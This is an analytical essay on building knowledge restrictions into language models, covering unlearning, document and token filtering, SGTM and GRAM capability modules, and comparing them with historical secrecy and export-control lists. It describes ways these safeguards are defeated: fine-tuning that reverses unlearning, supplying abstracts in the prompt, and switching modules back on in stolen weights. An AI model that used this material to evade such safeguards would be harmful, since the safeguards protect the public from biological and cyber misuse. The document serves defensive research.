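Anthropic could loosen its biology filter within two months because the filter sits outside the model. Fable 5 still contained the biological knowledge, so the company only had to change which questions reached it. A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous subject out of the model during training, or confine it to a part that the developer can switch off. Both are harder for an attacker to undo than a filter, but the developer has to name the subject and find the relevant text before training begins.

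The timing matters because a language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Later training mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge, for instance by following instructions or refusing some requests.

### What a developer can add afterwards

A developer has three main options once a model is finished. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, add a classifier like the one on Fable 5, or try "unlearning", which adjusts the model's weights to suppress knowledge of a subject.

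*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested two of these options on a finished model with 14 billion parameters. Beforehand, the model correctly answered 79.2% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and scored 79.7% on a mix of harmless biology and general knowledge. Plain refusal training cut the hazardous score to 1.9%, but it also cut the harmless score to 47.9% because the model began refusing ordinary questions. An unlearning method called RMU reduced the harmless score only to 72.7%, but left the hazardous score at 22.9%.

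A score of 22.9% is no better than guessing among four options. But when the RMU-treated model had to write out its answers, 13.8% of its replies to the hazardous questions still contained usable detail, according to at least one of three AI judges, compared with 45% for the original model.

Unlearning looks much weaker if an attacker can retrain the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so the problem mainly concerns models with published or stolen weights. Attackers without the weights, who can only use the model on a company's servers, have to rely on jailbreaks instead.

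### Leaving out documents

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it on biology related to weapons and measured what the models knew with fairly harmless questions about the same fields.

Their filter had two stages. An AI model first drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the collection, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then examined the rest, except in the strictest version, where the team dropped them all. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

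The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge but scored at about the level of guessing on the harder version of the biology test. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the missing subject, over ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after training could withstand.

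That attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a serious attacker could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

The researchers also found a simpler way to defeat the filter, which was to put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. The filtered models could use it to answer questions about biological threats because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and reason about new ones. An unlearning-style method called circuit breaking blocked this use of the abstract, but it also failed when the attackers retrained the model as well.

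### Leaving out individual words

Filtering whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and misses dangerous passages in otherwise ordinary pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) treated medicine as the forbidden subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens, and only half the tokens in the documents their classifier marked as medical were themselves medical.

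Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder. To find these tokens, they used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. They picked out 600 features connected with medicine, labelled the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with some neighbouring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. The classifier could then label the whole collection with little computation.

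A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models could still write fluent sentences about medicine, but the content was often nonsense. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

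Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. A developer who notices an omission during a training run therefore loses most of the benefit, even if they correct it immediately.

Labelling errors do similar damage. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but the model then learns less about permitted subjects.

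### Confining a subject to one part of the model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce this dependence on accurate labels. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains the model on all the text but steers the knowledge to be removed into a small reserved part of the model, which the developer later deletes. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia.

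The treatment of each article depended on its label:

- An article labelled as biology changed only the reserved part.
- An article labelled as harmless passed through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learned to work without it.
- An unlabelled article could change the whole model.

Once the labelled articles have made the reserved part good at biology, unlabelled biology articles mostly change that part too. The researchers call this absorption, and they measured it in a smaller model from which they meant to remove Spanish. With 144 million tokens of Spanish left unlabelled, the model kept only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens.

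To test how hard it was to restore the deleted biology knowledge, the team retrained the Wikipedia model on biology text until it matched an ordinary model on that subject. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science did as well as SGTM but removed more of the useful knowledge. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same level on everything else.

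### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to several subjects. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each sensitive subject its own capability module, a part of the model that is trained to hold knowledge of that subject and that the developer can switch off.

A language model consists of many layers, each containing a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a smaller auxiliary module beside it for each subject. The output of the combined block is a sum:

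output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting the virology module's m to 0 in every layer removes its contribution without retraining.

The training text arrives in labelled batches, which GRAM treated as follows in the main experiment. "Core" here includes everything in the model outside the modules.

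| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | Every part that ran |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The module every time, the core half the time |
| Text on another sensitive subject | The core and that subject's module | The module every time, the core half the time |

Training with the random modules gets the core to work with or without them. Letting virology text change the core half the time makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also keeps some virology knowledge when the module is off.

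Roland and colleagues scored the models with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, its ratio for virology is 0.60. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for forbidden ones. In practice the ratio for forbidden subjects stays well above 0, because a model that knows ordinary English can already predict much of a virology paper.

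In an early experiment on children's stories, the ratio was 0.88 for permitted topics and 0.69 for forbidden ones when text on sensitive topics never changed the core. When that text always changed the core, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. A developer has to choose a point between these extremes.

#### The test with 800 million parameters

For the main experiment, the team trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

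The researchers compared GRAM with five models trained on separately filtered data. One had seen none of the sensitive subjects, and each of the others had seen one. GRAM performed about as well as these models on general text and permitted subjects, and about as badly on forbidden ones, but it needed one training run instead of five. They then retrained the models on half a million tokens from each forbidden subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while the effect of an unlearning method mostly disappeared.

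Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run supports 2⁴ = 16 access profiles. A vaccine laboratory could have virology without nuclear physics, and a network security firm could have only cybersecurity. Filtering would need 16 training runs to offer the same choice. Roland and colleagues measured six of the 16 profiles: the five above and the one with every module on. The model worked well with every module on, even though it had never trained that way. The design also allows the other ten profiles, but the team did not report testing them.

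A competing method first trains a core model on filtered data, then adds a small adapter for each subject. It matched GRAM in the main comparison but generally got worse when several adapters were on at once. It requires the same early decision, because the core must never have learned the sensitive subjects.

#### Larger models and missing labels

The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested the profile that allowed only virology. As the models grew, they fell further behind an ordinary model on the forbidden subjects while staying close to it on general text. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, where the team did only one run each. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was also unusually high, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training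 procedure.

In a separate test with 400 million parameters, the researchers hid half of the labels. The filter had to treat unlabelled virology as ordinary text, so the filtered model learned from it. GRAM ran and updated every part of the model on unlabelled batches, relying on absorption to send most of the virology to the right module. With all the modules switched off, the remaining forbidden capability was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

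GRAM can therefore work when a developer fails to label many of the documents on a subject, but probably not when the developer overlooks the subject entirely. The researchers had named all four subjects and labelled half of the text on each. Absorption works only if a module has already begun to specialise. A subject that nobody names has no module, so the model will presumably store that knowledge in the core.

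### The cost of changing the list

The table shows what each method requires when the first list of subjects turns out to be wrong. Most entries are inferences from how the methods work, because the studies measured few of these requirements directly.

| Method | Removing a subject forgotten at the start | Restoring a subject removed needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | A new training run | Further training on the missing documents |
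| Token filtering | A new training run; starting 40% late is about ten times less effective | Further training on the missing text |
| SGTM | A new run with a part reserved for the subject | No training, if the developer kept a copy from before the deletion |
| GRAM | A new run with another module | Switching the module on |
| Refusal training | A short round of further training | Another short round, or a return to an earlier copy |
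| Output classifier | A new or retrained classifier | A looser classifier |
| Unlearning | A short round of further training | A return to an earlier copy |

Only the methods in the last three rows make it cheap to add a subject late, and they leave more of the capability for an attacker to recover. A developer can also put a classifier around the current model immediately and filter the subject from the next one's training data. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the extra cost may be small. Protection is weaker until that model is ready, and if the current model's weights have already been published, a new training run won't change the copies people have downloaded.

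Restoring a subject is usually easier. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently, though they did not measure the full cost. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option for models that stay on a company's servers. The company could give trusted users access to a database on the missing subject, since filtered models can use documents supplied in a prompt.

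Easy restoration also helps thieves. Anyone who steals a complete GRAM model can switch on every module, whereas someone who steals a filtered model still has to find the missing text and pay for the training. Before a public release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, leaving the published model without those subjects, much like a filtered one.

### Estimating the expected cost

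A developer can estimate the cost of a bad forecast from the coverage rate, the share of later restrictions that the first list had already named, and the retention rate, the share of the first list that is still restricted:

expected cost = N × (1 − C) × L + M × (1 − R) × U

N is the number of subjects the developer will eventually want to restrict, and C is the coverage rate. L is the average cost of dealing with a missed subject late, including any harm done in the meantime. M is the number of subjects on the first list, R is the retention rate, and U is the average cost of undoing a needless removal.

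The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer will eventually want to restrict ten subjects, and each one it misses counts as a loss of 20 units. Undoing a needless removal counts as a loss of 5 units with filtering but 0.5 with modules. The developer can choose between a short list of eight subjects, six of them among the ten, and a long list of 16, eight of them among the ten.

| Invented example | Coverage | Retention | Cost with filtering | Cost with modules |
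|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 60% | 75% | 80 + 10 = 90 | 80 + 1 = 81 |
| Long list | 80% | 50% | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 + 4 = 44 |

The longer list nearly halves the total with modules but reduces it only slightly with filtering, where undoing eight needless removals cancels most of the benefit. Modules do not improve the developer's forecast, but they reduce the penalty for including subjects that turn out to be harmless.

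The formula leaves out the cost of labelling, which rises with the number of subjects on the list. Extra modules also have a modest effect on performance. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from four to 20 in the children's stories, general performance stayed about the same, but the forbidden topics became slightly easier for the model to predict. They held the total amount of sensitive text constant, so each module had less to learn from.

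The formula also treats each missed subject as a separate expense, although one new training run can correct several omissions. If the developer would retrain after any omission, the relevant figure is the chance of missing at least one subject. For N subjects, each with the same independent chance C of being on the list, that chance is 1 − C^N. With ten subjects and a coverage rate of 90%, the developer has about a 65% chance of needing a new run.

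The relevant coverage rate depends on how specifically the developer must describe the subjects to be removed. For a module that holds all of virology, the developer needs to name only the broad heading, so the rate for broad headings applies. But switching that module off also removes harmless virology. A filter that removes only the dangerous parts needs a much more specific description, and Anthropic's frameworks covered far fewer of its later restrictions at that level of detail.

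### Overlap, scale and general skill

Removing knowledge under broad headings takes out useful material along with the dangerous, because the two overlap. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, which is valuable to almost everyone but also helps people break into computers. Lee and colleagues studied how a model trained to refuse dangerous questions represents biology internally. They found that 43% of the harmless virology questions in a standard test fell within the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. No choice of training data would separate such questions cleanly, and even the token filter, which was designed to spare biology, slightly reduced the model's knowledge of it.

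Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the dangerous knowledge and teach the model when to use it. They continued training an already trained model on text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then taught it to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them otherwise. Without the marker, the model's score on hazardous questions fell to 17.9% while its score on harmless ones stayed at 74.2%, a better combination than refusal training or RMU achieved. In another experiment, models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions.

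Rathi and Radford found, however, that a model trained with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. The two findings are compatible. A model that was never trained on medicine can tell a medical question from a recipe, but Rathi and Radford's filtered models had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. A model may therefore be able to refuse all questions about a field without training on that field, but refusing only some of them requires some understanding of the subject. The marker method also works only while the developer controls the weights, and someone must still identify the hazardous sentences.

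All the models trained from scratch in these experiments were small. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues describe their own as orders of magnitude smaller than leading systems. Filtering and GRAM both worked better at larger sizes, which is encouraging. But a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or look it up with a search tool. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the later stages of training would preserve the separation between modules.

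The tests mostly measured how well models predict text or answer exam questions, which only roughly indicates what someone could do with a model's help. This limitation matters most for abilities that depend more on reasoning than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing offensive text.

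Finding new mathematics is an even harder case. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in widely used encryption that apparently no public document had described, so a filter would have had no description to remove. A developer could leave out every paper on cryptography, but the model would still learn algebra, number theory and programming, and a user could supply a cryptography textbook in the prompt. GRAM's cybersecurity module included cryptography papers, and switching it off made the model worse at predicting such text. However, none of these experiments tested whether removing a subject stops a model from making discoveries in it.

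A developer could remove more of the underlying mathematics, but this would make the model less useful for science and engineering. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on methods it can add later, such as classifiers, refusals and limits on who may use the model.

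## How the cases compare

The cases range from a list of toxins to one court order, so no single measure fits them all. In the table, a dash means that no figure is possible, usually because officials made one decision or changed a number instead of revising a list.

| Case | Form of judgment | Period | Retention | Coverage | Correction lag | Direction | Main reason for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
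| Nuclear physics of nine substances | Topic table | 1948–59 | 0% | 0% | — | Looser | Unrecorded; probably civilian nuclear power |
| Magnetic fusion research | Default secrecy | 1955–59 | 0% | — | — | Looser | Little use in weapons (inferred) |
| Nuclear weapon design | Default secrecy | 1946–2026 | — | — | — | Slightly looser | Release of bare facts |
| Size of the US stockpile | Yearly decision | 1994–2026 | — | — | — | Both | Changes in how governments valued openness |
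| Gas centrifuge | Default secrecy, partly lifted | 1948–60 | — | — | 1–2 years | Tighter | A machine that worked |
| SILEX laser process | Default secrecy | 1992–2001 | — | — | — | Tighter | Commercial promise |
| Hydrogen bomb article | Court order | 1979 | — | — | 1 day to several years | Looser | Publication elsewhere |
| Human pathogens and toxins | Named list | 1997–2025 | 78% | 80% | 9 years or more | Both | New viruses; medical evidence |
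| All select agents | Named list | 2012–25 | 92% | 97% | 9 years or more | Mostly looser | Burden on research |
| Tier 1 agents | Named list | 2012–25 | 100% | 87% | — | Tighter | Severity of the added agents |
| Dual-use experiments | List of effects | 2004–12 | 86% | 71% | — | Both | Move from advice to rules |
| Dual-use experiments | List of effects | 2012–26 | 100% | 100% | — | Tighter | Lower tolerance for risk |
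| Bird flu papers | Case-by-case review | 2011–12 | — | — | — (reversed after 101 days) | Looser | Clarified results; no secure way to share |
| Computer speed | Threshold | 1992–2002 | — | — | 20 months | Looser, 974-fold | Wider availability |
| AI chips | Threshold | 2022–26 | — | — | — | Both | Loopholes; trade policy |
| Encryption keys | Threshold | 1992–2000 | — | — | 16 and 18 months | Looser | Commerce and foreign supply |
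| Intrusion software | One list entry | 2013–22 | 100% | — | 2½ to 7 years | Looser | Burden on security work |
| GPT-2 | Staged release | 2019 | — | — | 2–3 months | Looser | No strong evidence of misuse |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence order | June 2026 | — | — | — (withdrawn after 18 days) | Looser | New filter and company promises |
| Developers' frameworks | Named areas with thresholds | 2023–26 | 55% | 14% to 86% | 2 months (biology filter) | Both | New evidence; competition |

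Some of these percentages are based on very little data. The 0% coverage for nuclear physics is based on one item, lithium. The 86% for dual-use experiments means that six of the seven kinds named in 2004 reappeared in 2012, with two of them merged into one entry. The range for developers comes from Anthropic alone and depends on how specifically one reads its 2023 thresholds.

The rates also cover very different lengths of time. The list of human pathogens and toxins lost eight of its 36 entries in about 28 years, or less than 1% a year. The three AI developers dropped or demoted five of 11 areas in periods of 16 months to almost three years, or roughly a quarter of them a year. Eleven areas is a small sample, and OpenAI moved some of its areas to a research list instead of abandoning them, but no reasonable recount would bring the two rates close together.

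### A stable core with moving edges

The hypothesis of a stable core is hard to test fairly, because anyone can look back and call whatever survived the core. Officials did name a core in advance when they created Tier 1 of the select agent list in 2012. Since then they have removed none of its 13 agents and five of the other 53. But five removals chosen at random from the whole list would all have fallen outside Tier 1 about a third of the time. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because three of the five were *Brucella* species removed together.

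Weapon design is better evidence that official judgments are stable, since officials have released facts about it for 75 years while keeping the details secret. The toxins on the pathogen list also support this, as do biological weapons, which all three developers named at the start and still name.

The nuclear physics of uranium and plutonium counts against the hypothesis, because it would have looked as central as any other topic in 1948, yet officials had released it by 1959. Magnetic fusion went from almost total secrecy to openness in four years. Anthropic dropped hacking from its thresholds and then restricted Mythos Preview largely because of concerns about hacking, so a company can also misjudge which of its concerns are central.

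### Thresholds and named items

The computer and encryption limits strongly support the idea that numerical limits become outdated faster than lists of named items. Officials raised the computer limit almost a thousandfold in a decade, while the pathogen list kept most of its entries for nearly three decades.

Other numerical limits changed little. The conotoxin limit only doubled, and the smallest hydrogen bomb size that officials would acknowledge fell from 24 inches to 8 over 29 years. Magnetic fusion, a subject identified by name rather than by a number, became open much faster than either limit changed.

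How long a limit lasts depends on how quickly the quantity it is based on changes. The lethal dose of a poison stays the same, but processors keep getting faster, so limits based on their speed become outdated. AI developers' thresholds are based on what a model can do, which changes at least as fast as processor speed, so they will probably become outdated in the same way. Anthropic has already raised its threshold for AI research.

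### Quick additions and slow removals

Officials extended the pathogen controls after the anthrax letters of 2001, added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus to the list within weeks of the work's publication, and then took nine years to remove *Brucella*. These cases support the hypothesis, but others make it less secure.

SARS is the clearest example of a slow addition, since officials took nine years to list it. Several removals were fast. Officials raised the computer limits repeatedly within two years, the biosecurity board reversed its advice on the bird flu papers after 101 days, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order on Anthropic's models after 18 days.

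Officials removed restrictions fastest when the restrictions cost well-organised companies sales. Exporters of computers and encryption waited less than two years for a correction, while *Brucella* researchers and livestock groups waited nine. The companies' influence may explain this, and so may the type of evidence. Publicly breaking a 40-bit key proves that the key is weak, whereas the case for delisting *Brucella* rested on a general judgment about a disease that doctors had understood for decades. Officials may also have been slower with pathogens because a mistake could kill people.

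### Methods and objects

The last hypothesis is that judgments about methods, such as a way of enriching uranium, are less stable than judgments about objects, such as a bacterium. The centrifuge case fits, because officials relaxed its secrecy and then tried to restore it. Public-key encryption also fits, because outsiders discovered it within seven years.

Judgments about methods can outlast judgments about objects. The 2026 policy on risky biology repeats almost word for word the 2012 list of experimental effects, which describes what a method might achieve. IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) kept a method of attacking ciphers out of public view for at least 16 years. The limits on fast computers, which are objects, were the least durable in the table.

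The level of detail better predicts how long a restriction lasts. Officials could not keep general ideas secret, such as the existence of public-key encryption or the fact that implosion can set off a bomb, but they have protected dimensions, materials and manufacturing techniques for much longer. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon reached nearly the same conclusion in 1970.

### How long technical secrets last

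The Defense Science Board (1970) set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and cared about military advantage. The Pentagon asked them how long classified information could stay unknown to potential enemies.

They answered that tightly controlled information might remain secret for perhaps five years on average, but that the country should not count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one. In their summary they were more pessimistic, calling even five years unlikely. They thought rivals would learn secrets through independent discovery, spying or leaks, and noted that elaborate American and Soviet secrecy had not delayed British or Chinese hydrogen bombs for long.

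The task force thought secrecy was most useful close to design and production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques like those companies hide from competitors. It wanted basic research and most early development left open. The Pentagon, it estimated, could classify perhaps 90% less scientific and technical information, which would let guards and reviewers protect the rest properly. The task force also argued that secrecy slows technical progress in the country that imposes it. American microwave electronics and computing had advanced after the government released wartime research in 1946, and reactor research had sped up after a similar decision in the mid-1950s.

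The one-year and five-year figures were guesses, as the task force said of the five-year one. It had little time or staff and looked at only a few cases in detail. The older cases suggest a much wider range. Outsiders matched one of GCHQ's discoveries in under three years, while the approximate amount of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb stayed secret for 55 years.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, disagreed with such pessimism long before the task force met. In a 1948 speech quoted in *Security Classification of Information*, he said that the claim that no secret lasts "flies in the face of the facts", and cited a submarine-detection method that had stayed secret through the war. According to the same history, some conventional weapons technology has a useful life of about five years, while some nuclear information had stayed classified for more than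 40.

Presidents have not settled on a time limit for secrecy either. Kennedy's 1961 order automatically declassified one broad group of secrets after 12 years. A 1978 order made six years the general rule, a 1982 order abolished the fixed limits, and the current default is ten years.

The task force made an exception that applies directly to the cryptography findings of December 2026. It thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in working systems until they were fixed, as long as secrecy did not stop people from recognising or repairing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA are trying to restrict the information without preventing repairs, by withholding the details while telling everyone to replace the vulnerable methods.

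### Appeals against classification

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) is a rare outside check on agencies' judgments. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who requested it can appeal to the panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House. Only the president can overrule them.

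The totals to 2019 come from slides for the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The 2024 figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system and supplies the panel's staff.

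| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

The panel therefore overruled agencies at least partly on three in four documents. It has also become more willing to do so. An early count in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* put the share at 64% for the first 1,195 documents, which implies about 81% for those decided from then until 2019.

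The appeals don't show that three quarters of all classified documents are wrongly classified. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small core of researchers and historians has filed most of them, and these people are good at picking documents. The National Archives slides list the three people who received the most documents from 2015 to 2019. The panel released at least part of 363 of their 412 documents, or 88%. A partial release may also be a single paragraph, with the agency's main secret still withheld.

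Many of the documents are decades old, so an agency may have been right when it first classified them. The 2024 examples concern American involvement in Laos in 1961 and military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The panel also has no authority over Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act governs. Its record is better evidence of how reluctant agencies are to release old secrets than of how well they recognise dangerous technology.

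The evidence on delay is much stronger. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 without a ruling, while about 1,200 waited. At that pace it would need two decades to clear the backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. On 31 August 2026 it released 38 documents from the files of a former FBI official, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*. The appeal's number begins with 2008, the fiscal year in which the panel received it, according to the National Archives' *ISCAP Appeals Status Log*, so the requester had waited about 18 years.

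A correction in one case does not necessarily change an agency's habits. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the appeals panel's fairness but reported little effect on how some agencies classify. New procedures described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) require agencies to confirm that they have written the panel's rulings into their guidance. More than half of the pending appeals arose because an agency missed a deadline, and the panel may now send those back.

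### What the public record leaves out

Anyone who relies on declassification lists and appeals rulings will overestimate how unstable official judgments are. The Energy Department's list of nuclear declassifications shows what officials released but not how many secrets they kept, and the appeals panel rules only on documents that someone contested. Cases where secrecy prevented an attack are also hard to count, because there are no victims.

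The secrecy decisions that outsiders can examine reveal little about the whole. Suppose outsiders can examine 5% of an agency's decisions and find that 75% of those were wrong. The agency's overall error rate could be anywhere from just under 4%, if every hidden decision was right, to almost 99%, if every hidden decision was wrong. Both extremes are implausible, but we cannot use the sample to narrow the range unless we know how the visible decisions differ from the rest.

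Some of the missing evidence would make officials look worse. A secret can appear to hold while an adversary already has it. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which from the outside seemed among the best-guarded programmes in history. The hydrogen bomb reports at Los Alamos also sat on open shelves, and nobody knows who read them before 1979. Broad public categories and entries that nobody reviews also make official judgments look more stable than they are.

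The pathogen list and the export limits avoid part of this problem because every entry was public from the start and anyone can count how many remain. Their figures therefore deserve more weight than the nuclear ones, but they still measure only whether officials changed their minds. Nobody knows whether registering laboratories has prevented an attack, so a list that kept 92% of its entries might have saved thousands of lives or none.

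### Where AI differs

Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison raise several differences, including that AI is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and its progress is fast and uncertain. Four features of today's models matter most for forecasting restrictions.

Dangers are harder to predict with AI models because one model covers many fields. Microbiologists could draw up the pathogen list without thinking about encryption, but a model's developer has to anticipate dangers in biology, hacking, mathematics and AI research together. An improvement in general reasoning can raise the model's ability in all of them. Combining fields also makes correction less precise. The June 2026 order was a response to fears about hacking, but it also cut off a legal platform. Capability modules might allow a narrower response.

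Rapid progress also makes prediction harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests of a simulated attack on a company's network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at a cost of about £65 per full attempt. The 2024 review of the pathogen list took more than three times as long as that improvement. Frequent new models do help with correction in one way, because the next training run is seldom far away.

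Judgments about hosted models are far easier to correct than those in any of the older cases. Officials could not take back a published paper or a computer already in Russia, but a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did. It can also study users' requests and adjust a filter. It cannot retrieve answers people have already received, and it loses all these controls over a model whose weights are published. In the July tests, the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for the best earlier model with published weights. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest closed models managed on about half of the tasks. Withdrawing a hosted model therefore limits access to its capabilities only until someone publishes a comparable model.

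The developer both judges the danger and sells the product, which mostly affects how far anyone can trust its predictions. A company has an obvious reason to play down a danger that would delay a product. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that it may also have a reason to exaggerate, because alarming announcements make a model look powerful to investors. The computer industry had a similar conflict of interest when it forecast large numbers of fast servers, but officials made the decision.

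How likely a developer is to correct a filter depends on the kind of mistake. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless questions, and Anthropic loosened its biology filter in two months. If a filter lets too much through, paying users have little reason to object, and the people at risk may never find out. A historian who thinks an agency is hiding too much can appeal to a panel of other agencies, though the panel works slowly. No outside body appears to have similar power over a developer's decision to block or allow a subject.
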